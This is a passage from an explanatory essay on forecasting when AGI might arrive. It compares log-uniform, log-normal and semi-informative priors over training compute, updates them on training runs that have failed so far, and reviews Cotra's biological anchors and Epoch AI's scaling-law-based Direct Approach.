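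Raising the median by 2.5 orders of magnitude, with the tail mass unchanged, more than halves the conservative figure, whereas raising the log-uniform's end-point by five orders lowered its figure only from 15% to 12%. The curve's symmetry is another constraint. In the row with a median of 10^31, the median is midway between the bounds, so a 20% tail mass also puts 20% of the probability below 10^21 FLOP.

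Davidson guessed that another reasonable distribution would change his results by less than a factor of two. This is true for most of these comparisons with the log-uniform. It is borderline for the narrow curve, which gives half the log-uniform's conservative figure, and false for the curve centred on 10^36.

With a log-normal prior, greater confidence in the end-point can reduce the chance of early success. If the forecaster raises the confidence from 80% to 95% and keeps the median at 10^33.5, the standard deviation falls to 4.6 orders of magnitude and the conservative figure drops from 11% to 6%. Under the semi-informative prior, the same change raised the figure from 30% to 47%. The log-normal prior therefore has an advantage for anyone who finds the argument from evolution convincing but doesn't think it makes AGI any more likely at 10^24 FLOP.

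The median need not stay fixed, though, because some of the added confidence may come from thinking AGI is easier in general. If the median falls to 10^31.5, where a log-uniform prior with 95% confidence would put it, the log-normal prior gives 14% and 34%.

### The same prior in years

Suppose again that a forecaster is 90% confident that AGI will take no more than 1,000 years of research. The semi-informative prior with that confidence had a median of 111 years, and the log-normal can have the same median. The 1,000-year end-point is then the log-normal's 90th percentile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the median. That distance is 0.955 orders of magnitude, so the standard deviation s is 0.745 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5.6.

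The prior puts 37.4% of the probability in the first 64 years and 42.4% in the first 80. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 years is therefore (42.4 − 37.4)/62.6 = 8.0%. The semi-informative prior gave 8.4% and the log-uniform 6.8%.

| Years of failure | Chance per year at that point |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.96% |
| 50 | 0.61% |
| 64 | 0.55% |
| 500 | 0.17% |

The yearly chance peaks at about year seven and then declines, as Sweet describes. It is much lower after 500 years than after 50, which meets Davidson's common-sense condition and does not depend on an end-point. A forecaster with no end-point could choose the median and width on other grounds and still have a prior under which a long record of failure lowers the yearly chance.

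The log-normal prior is also less awkward in the early years. It gives a 0.3% chance of success in the first year, a third of the semi-informative prior's, and doesn't need the log-uniform prior's artificial ten-year start-point. It still gives an 8% chance of success in the first decade. Raising the probability of success by year 1,000 to 99%, while keeping the median at year 111, lowers the first-decade chance to 0.5% and raises the chance of success in the sixteen years after 64 years without success to 12%.

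### Why a bell curve?

The usual argument for a log-normal is that many quantities are products of other quantities. *Failure Distributions for ALT Designs*, in the manual for JMP's statistics software, describes a log-normal variable as the product of many small, positive, independent random quantities drawn from the same distribution. *Lognormal Distribution*, in a PTC software manual, recommends the distribution for failures in which effects multiply. In its example, stress opens a crack, and the stress increases as the crack grows.

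If the compute requirement for AGI is the product of the size of the system, the amount of training, the number of attempts and several other uncertain factors, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those factors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, provided that no single one dominates. The logarithm of the compute requirement should then be roughly normally distributed.

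The premises of this appealing argument are doubtful for AGI, and an example shows how much depends on them. Suppose the requirement is the product of four factors, each log-uniform over five orders of magnitude. Together they cover twenty orders of magnitude, the same width as the range from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP.

If the factors are independent, high values of some usually offset low values of others. The product then has a standard deviation of 2.9 orders of magnitude and a 0.5% chance of falling in the lowest three orders. If all four factors rise and fall together, the product is log-uniform over the whole range and that chance is 15%. If the factors are independent but one covers seventeen orders and the others cover one each, the chance is about 9%, and the distribution is nearly flat except at its ends.

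The factors are likely to be positively correlated. A better algorithm might reduce both the size of the system and the training it needs, and a demanding environment might increase both the length of each run and the number of runs.

The Open Philanthropy report shows how much an assumption of independence can affect a forecast. In a variant of the model with several achievements, Davidson applies Laplace's rule to each one that researchers have pursued without success since 1956. With one achievement left, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20%. With three left, it is 0.8%. It would still be 0.8% if researchers had already managed 997 out of 1,000, because under independence those successes are no evidence that the last three may also be easy. Davidson calls the assumption fairly unrealistic, although his own model requires it to hold only approximately, for two of the achievements.

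A forecaster who relies on independence between factors for the shape of the curve should also accept the width it implies. To produce the tail fit's standard deviation of 8.9 orders of magnitude, each of four equal, independent factors would have to cover about fifteen orders. Few people would claim to be that unsure about the size of a system or the number of attempts. A width of 8.9 orders is easier to explain as doubt about the whole approach, which affects every factor at once.

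Another problem is that the least demanding method that works sets the requirement. A product of factors might describe one method's requirement, but the lowest of several requirements need not be log-normal and will usually be below any given one. If three independent methods each had a median of 10^33.5 FLOP and a standard deviation of 8.9 orders of magnitude, the lowest requirement would have a median of about 10^26 FLOP. The forecaster should therefore fit the curve to beliefs about the least demanding method, which leaves the argument from products with little bearing on the choice of curve.

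Even if the premises held, they would give no information about the centre. A bell curve is a good summary when a forecaster has a best guess and a rough idea of how wrong it might be. With only two bounds, the forecaster would have to invent the best guess, and the near-term forecast would depend on it.

### Testing the shape on past work

A log-normal also has some support if similar quantities have followed one. Engineers often use it for the time needed to repair equipment, according to PTC. But repairing a machine differs from inventing a new technology, because somebody usually knows that the machine can work and has often fixed one like it before. Repair times are therefore closer to the example of the forty houses, where a good record exists, than to AGI.

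A good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to lecture notes from the Technion, there is no good "story" for why the log-normal is so common, and other flexible families, such as the gamma distribution, apparently fit the same data as well. Distributions that agree in the middle can differ greatly in the tail. The exponential distribution, the simplest member of the gamma family, puts 0.1% of the probability beyond ten times its median, while a log-normal with the same quartiles puts 2% beyond that point.

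A small sample can't show which tail is right. The log-logistic distribution, which is the semi-informative prior with one virtual success, puts about 2.2% of its probability beyond 44 times the median, and a log-normal with the same quartiles puts 1% there. Among fifty projects, the expected number finishing that late is about one under the log-logistic and half under the log-normal. For Davidson's eleven major advances, 44 times the median is 3,300 years, longer than any modern research field has existed, so the case for a thin tail for ambitious technologies has to come from the end-point.

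Mathematical conjectures look like a better source of long durations because we often know when they were posed and proved, though these records have problems too. Davidson's supplementary material includes an attempt to use proofs as a guide to AGI, and he also cites AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

The most serious problem is the bias from counting only finished projects. Suppose a hundred projects began 64 years ago, and their durations follow the log-normal with a median of 111 years and a standard deviation of 0.745 orders of magnitude. About 37 would have finished, half of them in less than 24 years. A forecaster who looked only at those 37 would conclude that 24 years was typical, when the true median is more than four times as long. The sample would also miss the long tail, because it would include no project that took more than 64 years.

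The standard correction keeps the unfinished projects in the sample. The forecaster calculates the probability density at the actual duration for each finished project, and the probability of a duration at least as long as the time so far for each unfinished one. The forecaster then chooses the m and s that maximize the product of all these numbers. This works only if someone kept a list of projects from the start. Abandoned projects need separate treatment, since people may have given up because the work was going badly.

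A list of notable conjectures may also be biased in the other direction, with too many long durations. A conjecture that someone proves within a month may never become well known, while one that stays open for a century becomes famous partly for that reason.

Past durations may not carry over to the future either. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that AI models have been solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of them open for decades. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by Astra, a then-unreleased model, including solutions to three further Erdős problems. If far more effort now goes into mathematics each year than it used to, a distribution fitted to how many years earlier conjectures took will overestimate how long future ones take. A distribution over total effort would be less affected, but nobody recorded how many hours people spent on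 each problem.

Even a perfect record of conjectures would test the shape of the distribution over years of human work, not training compute. The two distributions could have different shapes, so good data on conjectures would give only modest support to a bell curve between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP.

### Compromise shapes

A forecaster who likes the log-uniform prior's even spread but not its sharp cutoffs, or the log-normal prior's bell shape but not its arbitrary centre, can use a distribution between the two.

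One option is a **log-uniform with soft edges**, in which the forecaster averages over several possible end-points. Suppose the end-point is equally likely to be 10^36, 10^41 or 10^46 FLOP, with a 20% tail mass in each case. Each order of magnitude then gets about 4.2% of the probability below 10^36, 2.4% from there to 10^41, and 1.1% from there to 10^46, so the probability per order falls in three smaller steps instead of one large one. The chances for 2036 are 16% and 30%, slightly higher than with a single end-point at 10^41, because the lowest end-point raises the probability of the lower orders by more than the highest one reduces it. The forecaster can average over start-points too, but by 2020 the levels where this would matter had already been tried without success.

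**Two log-uniform pieces** suit a forecaster who has a best guess but no view about the shape of the distribution around it. They spread half of the probability evenly between the start-point and the best guess, and the rest, apart from the tail mass, evenly between the best guess and the end-point. With a best guess of 10^36 FLOP and a 20% tail mass, the lower fifteen orders of magnitude get 3.3% each and the upper five get 6% each. The chances for 2036 are 12% and 23%. A log-normal with the same median and tail mass gives 5% and 14%. Since the best guess is the same, these chances are lower because the bell curve puts so little probability near the start-point.

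The third option is a mixture, which is a weighted average of several priors. An equal mixture of the log-uniform and the log-normal, with the log-normal cut off at the start-point and refitted, gives 14% and 28%. The forecaster has to average the unconditional probabilities before ruling out the levels that have already failed, because a prior that gave early success a higher probability should get less weight after failure.

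A more useful mixture combines a log-normal with a chance that no amount of computation is enough. If that chance is 10%, and the overall median stays at 10^33.5 and the total tail mass at 20%, the log-normal part has a median of 10^32.5 and a standard deviation of 6.9 orders of magnitude. The forecast for 2036 barely changes, at 11% and 25%, but the results at much larger amounts of computation are much more sensible. The chance of success in the next order of magnitude, given failure so far, peaks at about 12% near 10^38 FLOP, then falls to 6% after failure at 10^46 and about 1% after failure at 10^51. The log-normal alone gave 24% at that last point.

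## Updating on failure so far and turning compute into dates

The forecasts to 2036 in the last two sections began from GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020. Developers have since used more than a thousand times as much compute on a single system, so anyone who applies these priors today has to update them first. The procedure is:

1. Define the technology precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it exists.
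2. Find the largest amount of the input that anyone has tried without success.
3. Strike out every level up to that amount and rescale the rest of the prior.
4. Forecast how fast the input will grow.
5. Read off the chance of success by the level that the forecast gives for each year.

Rescaling the prior takes only arithmetic, but the other steps need evidence. A mistake in one of those steps can currently matter more than the choice between a log-uniform and a log-normal prior.

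### The largest run so far

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 5.7 orders of magnitude above the start-point of 10^21 and half of 10^27, the level that Davidson's conservative case reaches in 2036.

Developers may have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models released since early 2025. Two rough estimates suggest how far out of date the record might be. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Sixteen more months of that growth after Grok 4 would bring the largest run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known data centre has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s,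 a widely used Nvidia chip that performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. A three-month run using the whole site at 40% of that speed would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The forecast isn't very sensitive to how much compute developers have already tried without success. If they have failed at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the log-uniform prior gives a 16.3% chance of success within the next three orders of magnitude, compared with 15.5% if they have only reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

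It is still worth deciding in advance how to measure the level of compute. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will rely first on developers' own statements, then on Epoch AI's estimates, and will consult experts if neither is available.

The forecaster also has to judge how thoroughly developers have searched the levels of compute they have reached. Few companies can afford the largest runs, and each run tests only one design. The log-uniform prior puts 22.8% of its probability below 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If developers have tried only half of the promising methods at those levels, the forecaster should remove half of that probability, or 11.4%, leaving a total of 88.6%. The next three orders of magnitude then have a 12/88.6 = 13.5% chance of containing the requirement. The 11.4% that was kept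 becomes a 13% chance that AGI is possible with an amount of compute that developers have already used.

### The next three orders of magnitude

The calculations below assume that a proper search up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP has failed, and give the probability that the requirement lies within the next three orders of magnitude. With a 20% tail mass, the log-uniform prior gives 3/(25 − 5.7) = 15.5%. The log-normal with the same median and tail mass puts 77.7% of its probability above the level reached, including 11.2% in the next three orders of magnitude, so it gives 11.2/77.7 = 14.4%. The semi-informative prior gives 3/(5 + 5.7 + 3) = 22% at 80% confidence in the end-point, and 3/(20 + 5.7 + 3) = 10.5% at 50% confidence.

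| Level reached without success | Log-uniform | Log-normal | Semi-informative, 80% by 10^41 | Semi-informative, 50% by 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 12% | 6.8% | 38% | 13% |
| 10^23.7 (Davidson's figure for 2020) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 28% | 11.7% |
| 10^26.7 (Grok 4) | 15.5% | 14.4% | 22% | 10.5% |
| 10^29.7 | 18.4% | 19.4% | 18% | 9.5% |

The log-uniform and log-normal priors are now more similar because failure so far has ruled out the lowest orders of magnitude, where they differed most. The log-normal puts an average of 2.1% in each order between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, about half of the log-uniform's 4%, and 3.7% in each of the next three orders. The two priors also have almost the same probability left, 77.7% and 77.2%.

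The two priors agree partly because they were given the same median. A log-normal centred on 10^36 FLOP, with the same 20% tail mass, gives only a 9% probability for the next three orders of magnitude, while one centred on 10^31 gives 15%. Someone with a good reason to expect a high requirement should still prefer the lower probability.

The semi-informative prior's chance falls while the other two rise, so with 80% confidence in the end-point, all three would give 18% or 19% after failure at 10^29.7 FLOP. They would then move apart again. The figures in the last column are lower because they are based on lower confidence.

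### From orders of magnitude to years

If compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, it takes about 4.3 years to grow by three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which gives a range of 5.0 to 3.9 years.

Spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49. The product, 5.2, is close to the measured growth in compute. Three more orders of magnitude at this rate would make the largest run roughly 200 times as expensive, or about $200 billion for a company that now spends $1 billion. Total capital spending on AI, by all companies and for all purposes, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

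The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled annually. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. Continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually.

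The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023. At the current rate, an increase of three orders of magnitude would take seven and a half years.

Construction time also limits compute growth, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, 2.5 times as much as today's largest site. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase more than sixfold over the same period, so developers would have to run their chips for longer or train across several sites.

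Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If nothing replaced that third, compute would grow about threefold a year, and growing by three orders of magnitude would take more than six years.

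The table shows how different slowdowns change the forecast. Each row starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, and each pair of figures gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2036. "Flat spending" means that a training run's budget stays constant while chips keep improving by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Growth in the largest training run | Orders added by 2030 and 2036 | Log-uniform | Log-normal |
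|---|---|---|---|
| Five times a year throughout | 2.8, 7.0 | 15%, 36% | 13%, 37% |
| Five times until the end of 2028, then 2.5 times | 2.2, 4.6 | 11%, 24% | 10%, 23% |
| Five times until the end of 2028, then flat spending | 1.7, 2.8 | 9%, 14% | 8%, 13% |
| Flat spending from the end of 2026 | 0.7, 1.7 | 4%, 9% | 3%, 8% |

The 2036 figure varies by a factor of four across growth paths but by about one percentage point between these two priors, so a forecaster should average over several paths. This is easy with the log-uniform, because the probability it gives is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude covered. The four paths add an average of 4.0 orders by 2036, which gives 4.0/19.3 = 21%.

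This averaging treats the growth of compute as independent of how hard AGI is, which is probably wrong. Davidson points out that companies would spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier systems had shown promise. A slowdown in spending would therefore delay attempts with larger amounts of compute, and might also be evidence that AGI is further away.

Some forecasters will also rule out success in the near future because today's systems fall too far short. They can do this by excluding levels that nobody has reached yet. If the next order of magnitude is certain to fail, the log-uniform chance for the next three orders drops from 15.5% to 2/18.3 = 11%. Davidson made a similar adjustment in 2021 by assuming that there would be no AGI by 2025, which lowered his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

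### Raw compute or adjusted compute

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation. A forecaster can ignore this and count raw FLOP, or count *adjusted* FLOP, the amount the same result would have taken with the algorithms of some fixed year.

A failed run at 10^25 FLOP in 2023 doesn't show that 10^25 FLOP will be too little in 2035, when developers may have much better methods. A forecaster who uses raw FLOP rules out that level permanently, while one who uses FLOP adjusted for better methods can count a new run of the same size as a new attempt.

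Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis in which the training compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold (0.23 orders of magnitude) a year.

More recent figures for language models mostly concern running them. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. These falls reflect cheaper chips as well as better software, so they don't measure savings in training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Raw FLOP can therefore understate useful capacity, but this comparison doesn't estimate training efficiency either.

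Suppose that algorithms have made training three times as efficient every year since 2020 and continue to do so. Five years of progress adds 2.4 orders of magnitude, which makes Grok 4 equivalent to 10^29.1 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Over the next 4.3 years, adjusted compute grows by 3 orders of magnitude from larger runs and 2.05 from better algorithms. The log-uniform prior then gives a chance of 5.05/(25 − 8.1) = 30%, twice the figure without the adjustment for algorithms. At the ImageNet rate, the chance is 22%.

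The start-point, end-point, level reached and forecast all have to be in the same units, as the table shows. The table is based on the log-uniform prior and a threefold improvement each year.

| What the forecaster adjusts | Level reached | End-point | Orders added in 4.3 years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^26.7 | 10^41 | 3.0 | 15.5% |
| Only the level reached | 10^29.1 | 10^41 | 3.0 | 18% |
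| Only the forecast | 10^26.7 | 10^41 | 5.05 | 26% |
| Everything, to 2020 algorithms | 10^29.1 | 10^41 | 5.05 | 30% |
| Everything, to 2025 algorithms | 10^26.7 | 10^38.6 | 5.05 | 30% |
| The level to 2020 algorithms, the end-point to 2025 algorithms | 10^29.1 | 10^38.6 | 5.05 | 36% |

The two consistent adjustments agree because changing the reference year moves everything by the same 2.4 orders of magnitude, including the start-point, which falls to 10^18.6 FLOP in the row for 2025 algorithms. Mixing units can raise or lower the result.

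Consistent units aren't enough to show which version is better, because a prior over raw compute may already allow for algorithmic progress. Forecasters put probability on requirements far below evolution compute partly because researchers might find methods that need less compute. A forecaster who keeps that prior and also adds orders of magnitude for better algorithms counts the same progress twice. The prior for adjusted compute should describe the requirement with 2020 algorithms only, so it should probably put more probability on high requirements and in the tail. The 30% is therefore likely to be too high, and 15.5% may be too low if the raw prior doesn't fully allow for later methods.

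The choice between raw and adjusted compute matters most if spending stops growing. Raw compute would then rise by only 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, but adjusted compute would rise by 0.65, nearly as fast as raw compute rises today. Efficiency gains on familiar tasks may not carry over to AGI, though. For example, training an image classifier with 44 times less compute is weak evidence of how much compute an evolutionary search would need.

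Davidson says future work could also define a trial by research labour and compute together. From the ImageNet result, he estimates that one doubling of all past research effort does as much for AI as about 5.5 doublings of training compute. He thinks this figure may be too low because researchers also contribute in ways that the test doesn't measure, such as discovering new designs.

### When the milestone is vague

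Every figure so far depends on the assumption that nobody has built AGI, and updating on failure makes no sense if people can't agree on whether the attempts failed.

The newest systems are harder to judge because their abilities are uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities and a record score in mathematics, but it was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. These results don't settle whether a system can do "virtually any cognitive task". People might still disagree about whether a system counts as AGI if it can do most of the tasks that matter to them but fails at a few.

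A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that an existing system would meet the definition in a fair test can't simply rule out the compute levels that developers have already reached. Their probability that a qualifying system will exist after three more orders of magnitude is 0.2 + 0.8 × 15.5%, or 32%. Of that 32%, 20 percentage points come from uncertainty about whether an existing system already qualifies, which larger training runs won't resolve.

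The cost condition in the definition causes another problem. A system that could do every task might fail to meet the definition at first because it was too expensive to run, then meet it a year later because prices had fallen. AGI would then have arrived without any increase in training compute, at a level the forecaster had already ruled out. Because running costs have been falling fast, a forecaster who cares mainly about ability should drop the cost condition or treat it as a separate milestone.

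Another mistake is to raise the standard each time a system meets it. Systems would then fail at every level of compute, however easy the original goal was, so those failures would be no evidence that AGI is hard. Lowering the standard to fit a new system would make success equally uninformative. The forecaster should write down the test before looking at the results.

A change of milestone may also require new bounds for the log-uniform. The Open Philanthropy report discusses whether its method would give the same forecast for a chess grandmaster program or a superintelligent system as for AGI. Davidson replies that the inputs should differ, but admits that his subjective way of choosing them might not respond to small changes in the goal. Chess programs reached grandmaster strength on computers that could not have performed 10^21 FLOP in two weeks, so the start-point would have been too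 high for them. The argument from evolution supports an end-point for human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show that the same compute would produce anything far beyond it.

When a definition has several reasonable readings, it is better to forecast each one separately. The forecaster can then mark the weaker version as achieved and keep updating the forecast for the stronger one to account for continued failure.

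### Adding a chance that AGI is impossible

The Open Philanthropy report tests the effect of assigning a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. In the aggressive case, this lowers the log-uniform forecast for 2036 from 28% to 22%.

The calculation is another case of striking out what has failed. By 2020, developers had covered 2.7 orders at 4% each, so the log-uniform prior had given them an 89.2% chance of failing up to that point. If AGI is impossible, failure was certain. The weight on impossibility therefore rises from 20% to

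0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.892) = 22%.

The remaining 78% multiplied by 28% gives the new forecast of 22%.

Other priors change more. One of Davidson's compute models starts in 1956 and treats research and compute as equally important. Its estimate falls from 22% to 11%, and its weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 50%. The model had given success by 2020 a much higher probability, so failure counts more heavily against it.

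With Grok 4 as the level reached, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 24%, and the log-uniform chance of success in the next three orders of magnitude falls from 15.5% to 11.7%. This calculation adds the initial 20% to a prior that already has a 20% tail mass, leaving only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for success by 10^41 FLOP. That is reasonable if the tail covered only finite but very large requirements. If the tail already includes impossibility, the 15.5% needs no adjustment.

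### Weighting several priors

Someone who can't decide between the priors can give each a weight, but the weights have to change as attempts fail. The Open Philanthropy report returns to its red button example to show why. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button can never make a sound, and a 50% chance that each press has a 50% chance of making one. If he keeps these weights fixed, he gives every press a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of a sound in the first three presses. This contradicts his 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

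To avoid this, the forecaster multiplies each prior's weight by the probability it assigned to the failures so far, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100%. The table starts with equal weights at 10^21 FLOP, and each prior assigns an 80% probability to success by the end-point before any conditioning.

| Prior | Starting weight | Chance it gave to failure up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Weight now | Chance for the next three orders |
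|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 33% | 77% | 37% | 15.5% |
| Log-normal | 33% | 85% | 41% | 14.4% |
| Semi-informative | 33% | 47% | 22% | 22% |

The weighted chance is 16.5%, compared with 17.3% if the weights had stayed equal. The semi-informative prior loses a third of its weight because more than half of its probability was on levels that failed.

A forecast that covers many years should keep updating the weights on its priors, since the later years matter only if the technology hasn't been developed by then. Averaging the priors' unconditional probabilities before conditioning on failure, as in the mixture of the log-uniform and the log-normal, does this automatically.

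If the update counts the failures so far, the starting weights must not count them too. Such double counting is hard to avoid when someone chose a prior's start-point recently. A prior that begins at 10^21 FLOP treats every earlier failure as certain, so it gains weight against a prior that begins in 1956 and gives early success some chance. In one of Davidson's comparisons, the weight on the prior based on evolution compute rises from 50% to 55% against a calendar-year prior. That gain is justified only if the argument for starting at 10^21 FLOP would have been equally convincing in 1956, before anyone knew that the smaller attempts would fail.

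## How published AI forecasts have set their distributions

Published forecasts based on computation rarely use a single log-uniform or log-normal distribution for the whole requirement. Forecasters usually split the requirement into parts, or average several hypotheses about it, and choose a distribution for each part or hypothesis. Most of these distributions are log-uniform, log-normal or similar, so forecasters have to choose between an even spread and a bell curve several times.

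### Six anchors in one distribution

Cotra averaged six distributions for the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Each starts from a different hypothesis, and she weighted each hypothesis by how likely it seemed to describe the method that works with the least compute.

| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
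| Short-horizon neural network | A network that does about ten times as much computation as a brain, with feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network that does as much computation as the short-horizon one, but with feedback after one to 32 years and only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
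| Long-horizon neural network | Feedback within weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Evolution compute | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement larger than the evolution hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

For the neural-network hypotheses, she multiplied the computation a model performs per subjective second by the horizon length and the number of training examples. A subjective second is the time a model takes to do what a person does in one second. The horizon length is how much subjective time must pass before developers can tell whether a change to the model has helped. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values) raised to a power of about 0.8.

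Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and used a log-uniform distribution within each of three ranges: one to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million, and a million to a billion (about 32 years). (Her report says the long range starts at 8.8 hours, but that is the median of the medium range and would make the long range 4.5 orders of magnitude wide instead of three.) Assuming one of the three hypotheses is right, her weights work out to about 10% per order of magnitude in the short range, 15% in the medium range and 8% in the long range.

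The compute requirement also depends heavily on how skills with different horizons combine. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to skills with a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude.

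For the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, Cotra multiplied the biological total by a skewed log-normal (a bell curve with one side stretched out) with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. The lifetime multiplier has a median of 1,000 and a longer tail above it. She chose 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", though partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. The evolution multiplier has a median of one and a longer tail below it, because much less computation might be enough. The evolution estimate is therefore the median of one component, not an end-point for the whole distribution.

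Cotra set two of the weights by subtraction. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, and gave 80% to those requiring less, which left 10% for evolution. Of that 80%, the four hypotheses requiring the least compute had 65%, which left 15% for the long-horizon network.

To account for past failure, she cut the probability of low compute requirements. The cut fades out between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, and it halved the probability of a requirement of 10^25 FLOP. It removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of each of the others. She calls the effect on the lifetime hypothesis almost a factor of two, but a hypothesis that loses 30% of its probability should keep 70% of its weight relative to one that loses nothing. The difference hardly matters because the lifetime hypothesis has a final weight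 of only 5%.

Cotra also used as evidence the fact that, by 2020, nobody had trained a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She estimated that training one would cost about $200 million if training needs grew as they do for ordinary neural networks, but only $2 million to $3 million if the genome hypothesis were right. The lack of such a model was therefore unsurprising under the first hypothesis but counted against the second. Evidence like this can shift weight between hypotheses long before anyone can afford the compute that either one requires for transformative AI.

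A simple approximation of the combined distribution treats all six components as ordinary log-normals with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, then applies her cut for past failure. The cut removes 35% of the lifetime distribution and 12% of the short-horizon one, close to her figures. The other two columns use the running example's bounds and 20% tail mass, with the same cut.

| Chance that the requirement is below | Cotra's mixture, approximated | Log-uniform | Log-normal |
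|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 10^31 | 23% | 29% | 26% |
| 10^34 | 40% | 43% | 42% |
| 10^36 | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| 10^41 | 77% | 76% | 76% |

The mixture of estimates based on brains, genomes and horizons is never more than about six percentage points from an even spread, mainly because the six medians are scattered across the range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. The match depends somewhat on the assumed standard deviation. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the mixture would put 20% of its probability below 10^31 FLOP and 82% below 10^41 FLOP.

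### A requirement calculated from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecasting model released in 2023, uses measurements of language models instead of biological anchors. The method comes from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They ask how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing a trained expert could not tell from a person's, even over a long text. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer of the method, points out that the method assumes an AI that passes such a test is as competent as a human at the task. Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers as the task because automating research would probably transform the economy.

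The calculation starts from a *scaling law*, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error that larger models and more data reduce. The central values of α and β are 0.34 and 0.28.

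The shortfall also measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. If the shortfall is smaller, the judge has to read more before deciding. Human judges use the evidence less efficiently, so Epoch AI multiplies the length an ideal judge needs by a "slowdown factor". This factor has a log-normal distribution with a median of 53, a 15th percentile of 9.8 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI drew on an internal poll for these numbers and calls the factor perhaps its most subjective input. The length of text over which the model has to pass as human also has a log-normal distribution, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

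The median length is about 21,000 tokens, so with a slowdown factor of 53 an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. For odds of nine to one, the shortfall has to be ln(9)/400, or about 0.0055 per token. The minimum compute needed to reach this shortfall is roughly 10^34 FLOP, using Epoch AI's central values and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

This result is very sensitive to the two polled inputs. Reducing the shortfall by a factor of ten takes about 870 times as many parameters (10^(1/0.34)) and 3,700 times as much data (10^(1/0.28)), which together require about three million times as much compute. A tenfold error in the slowdown factor therefore changes the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

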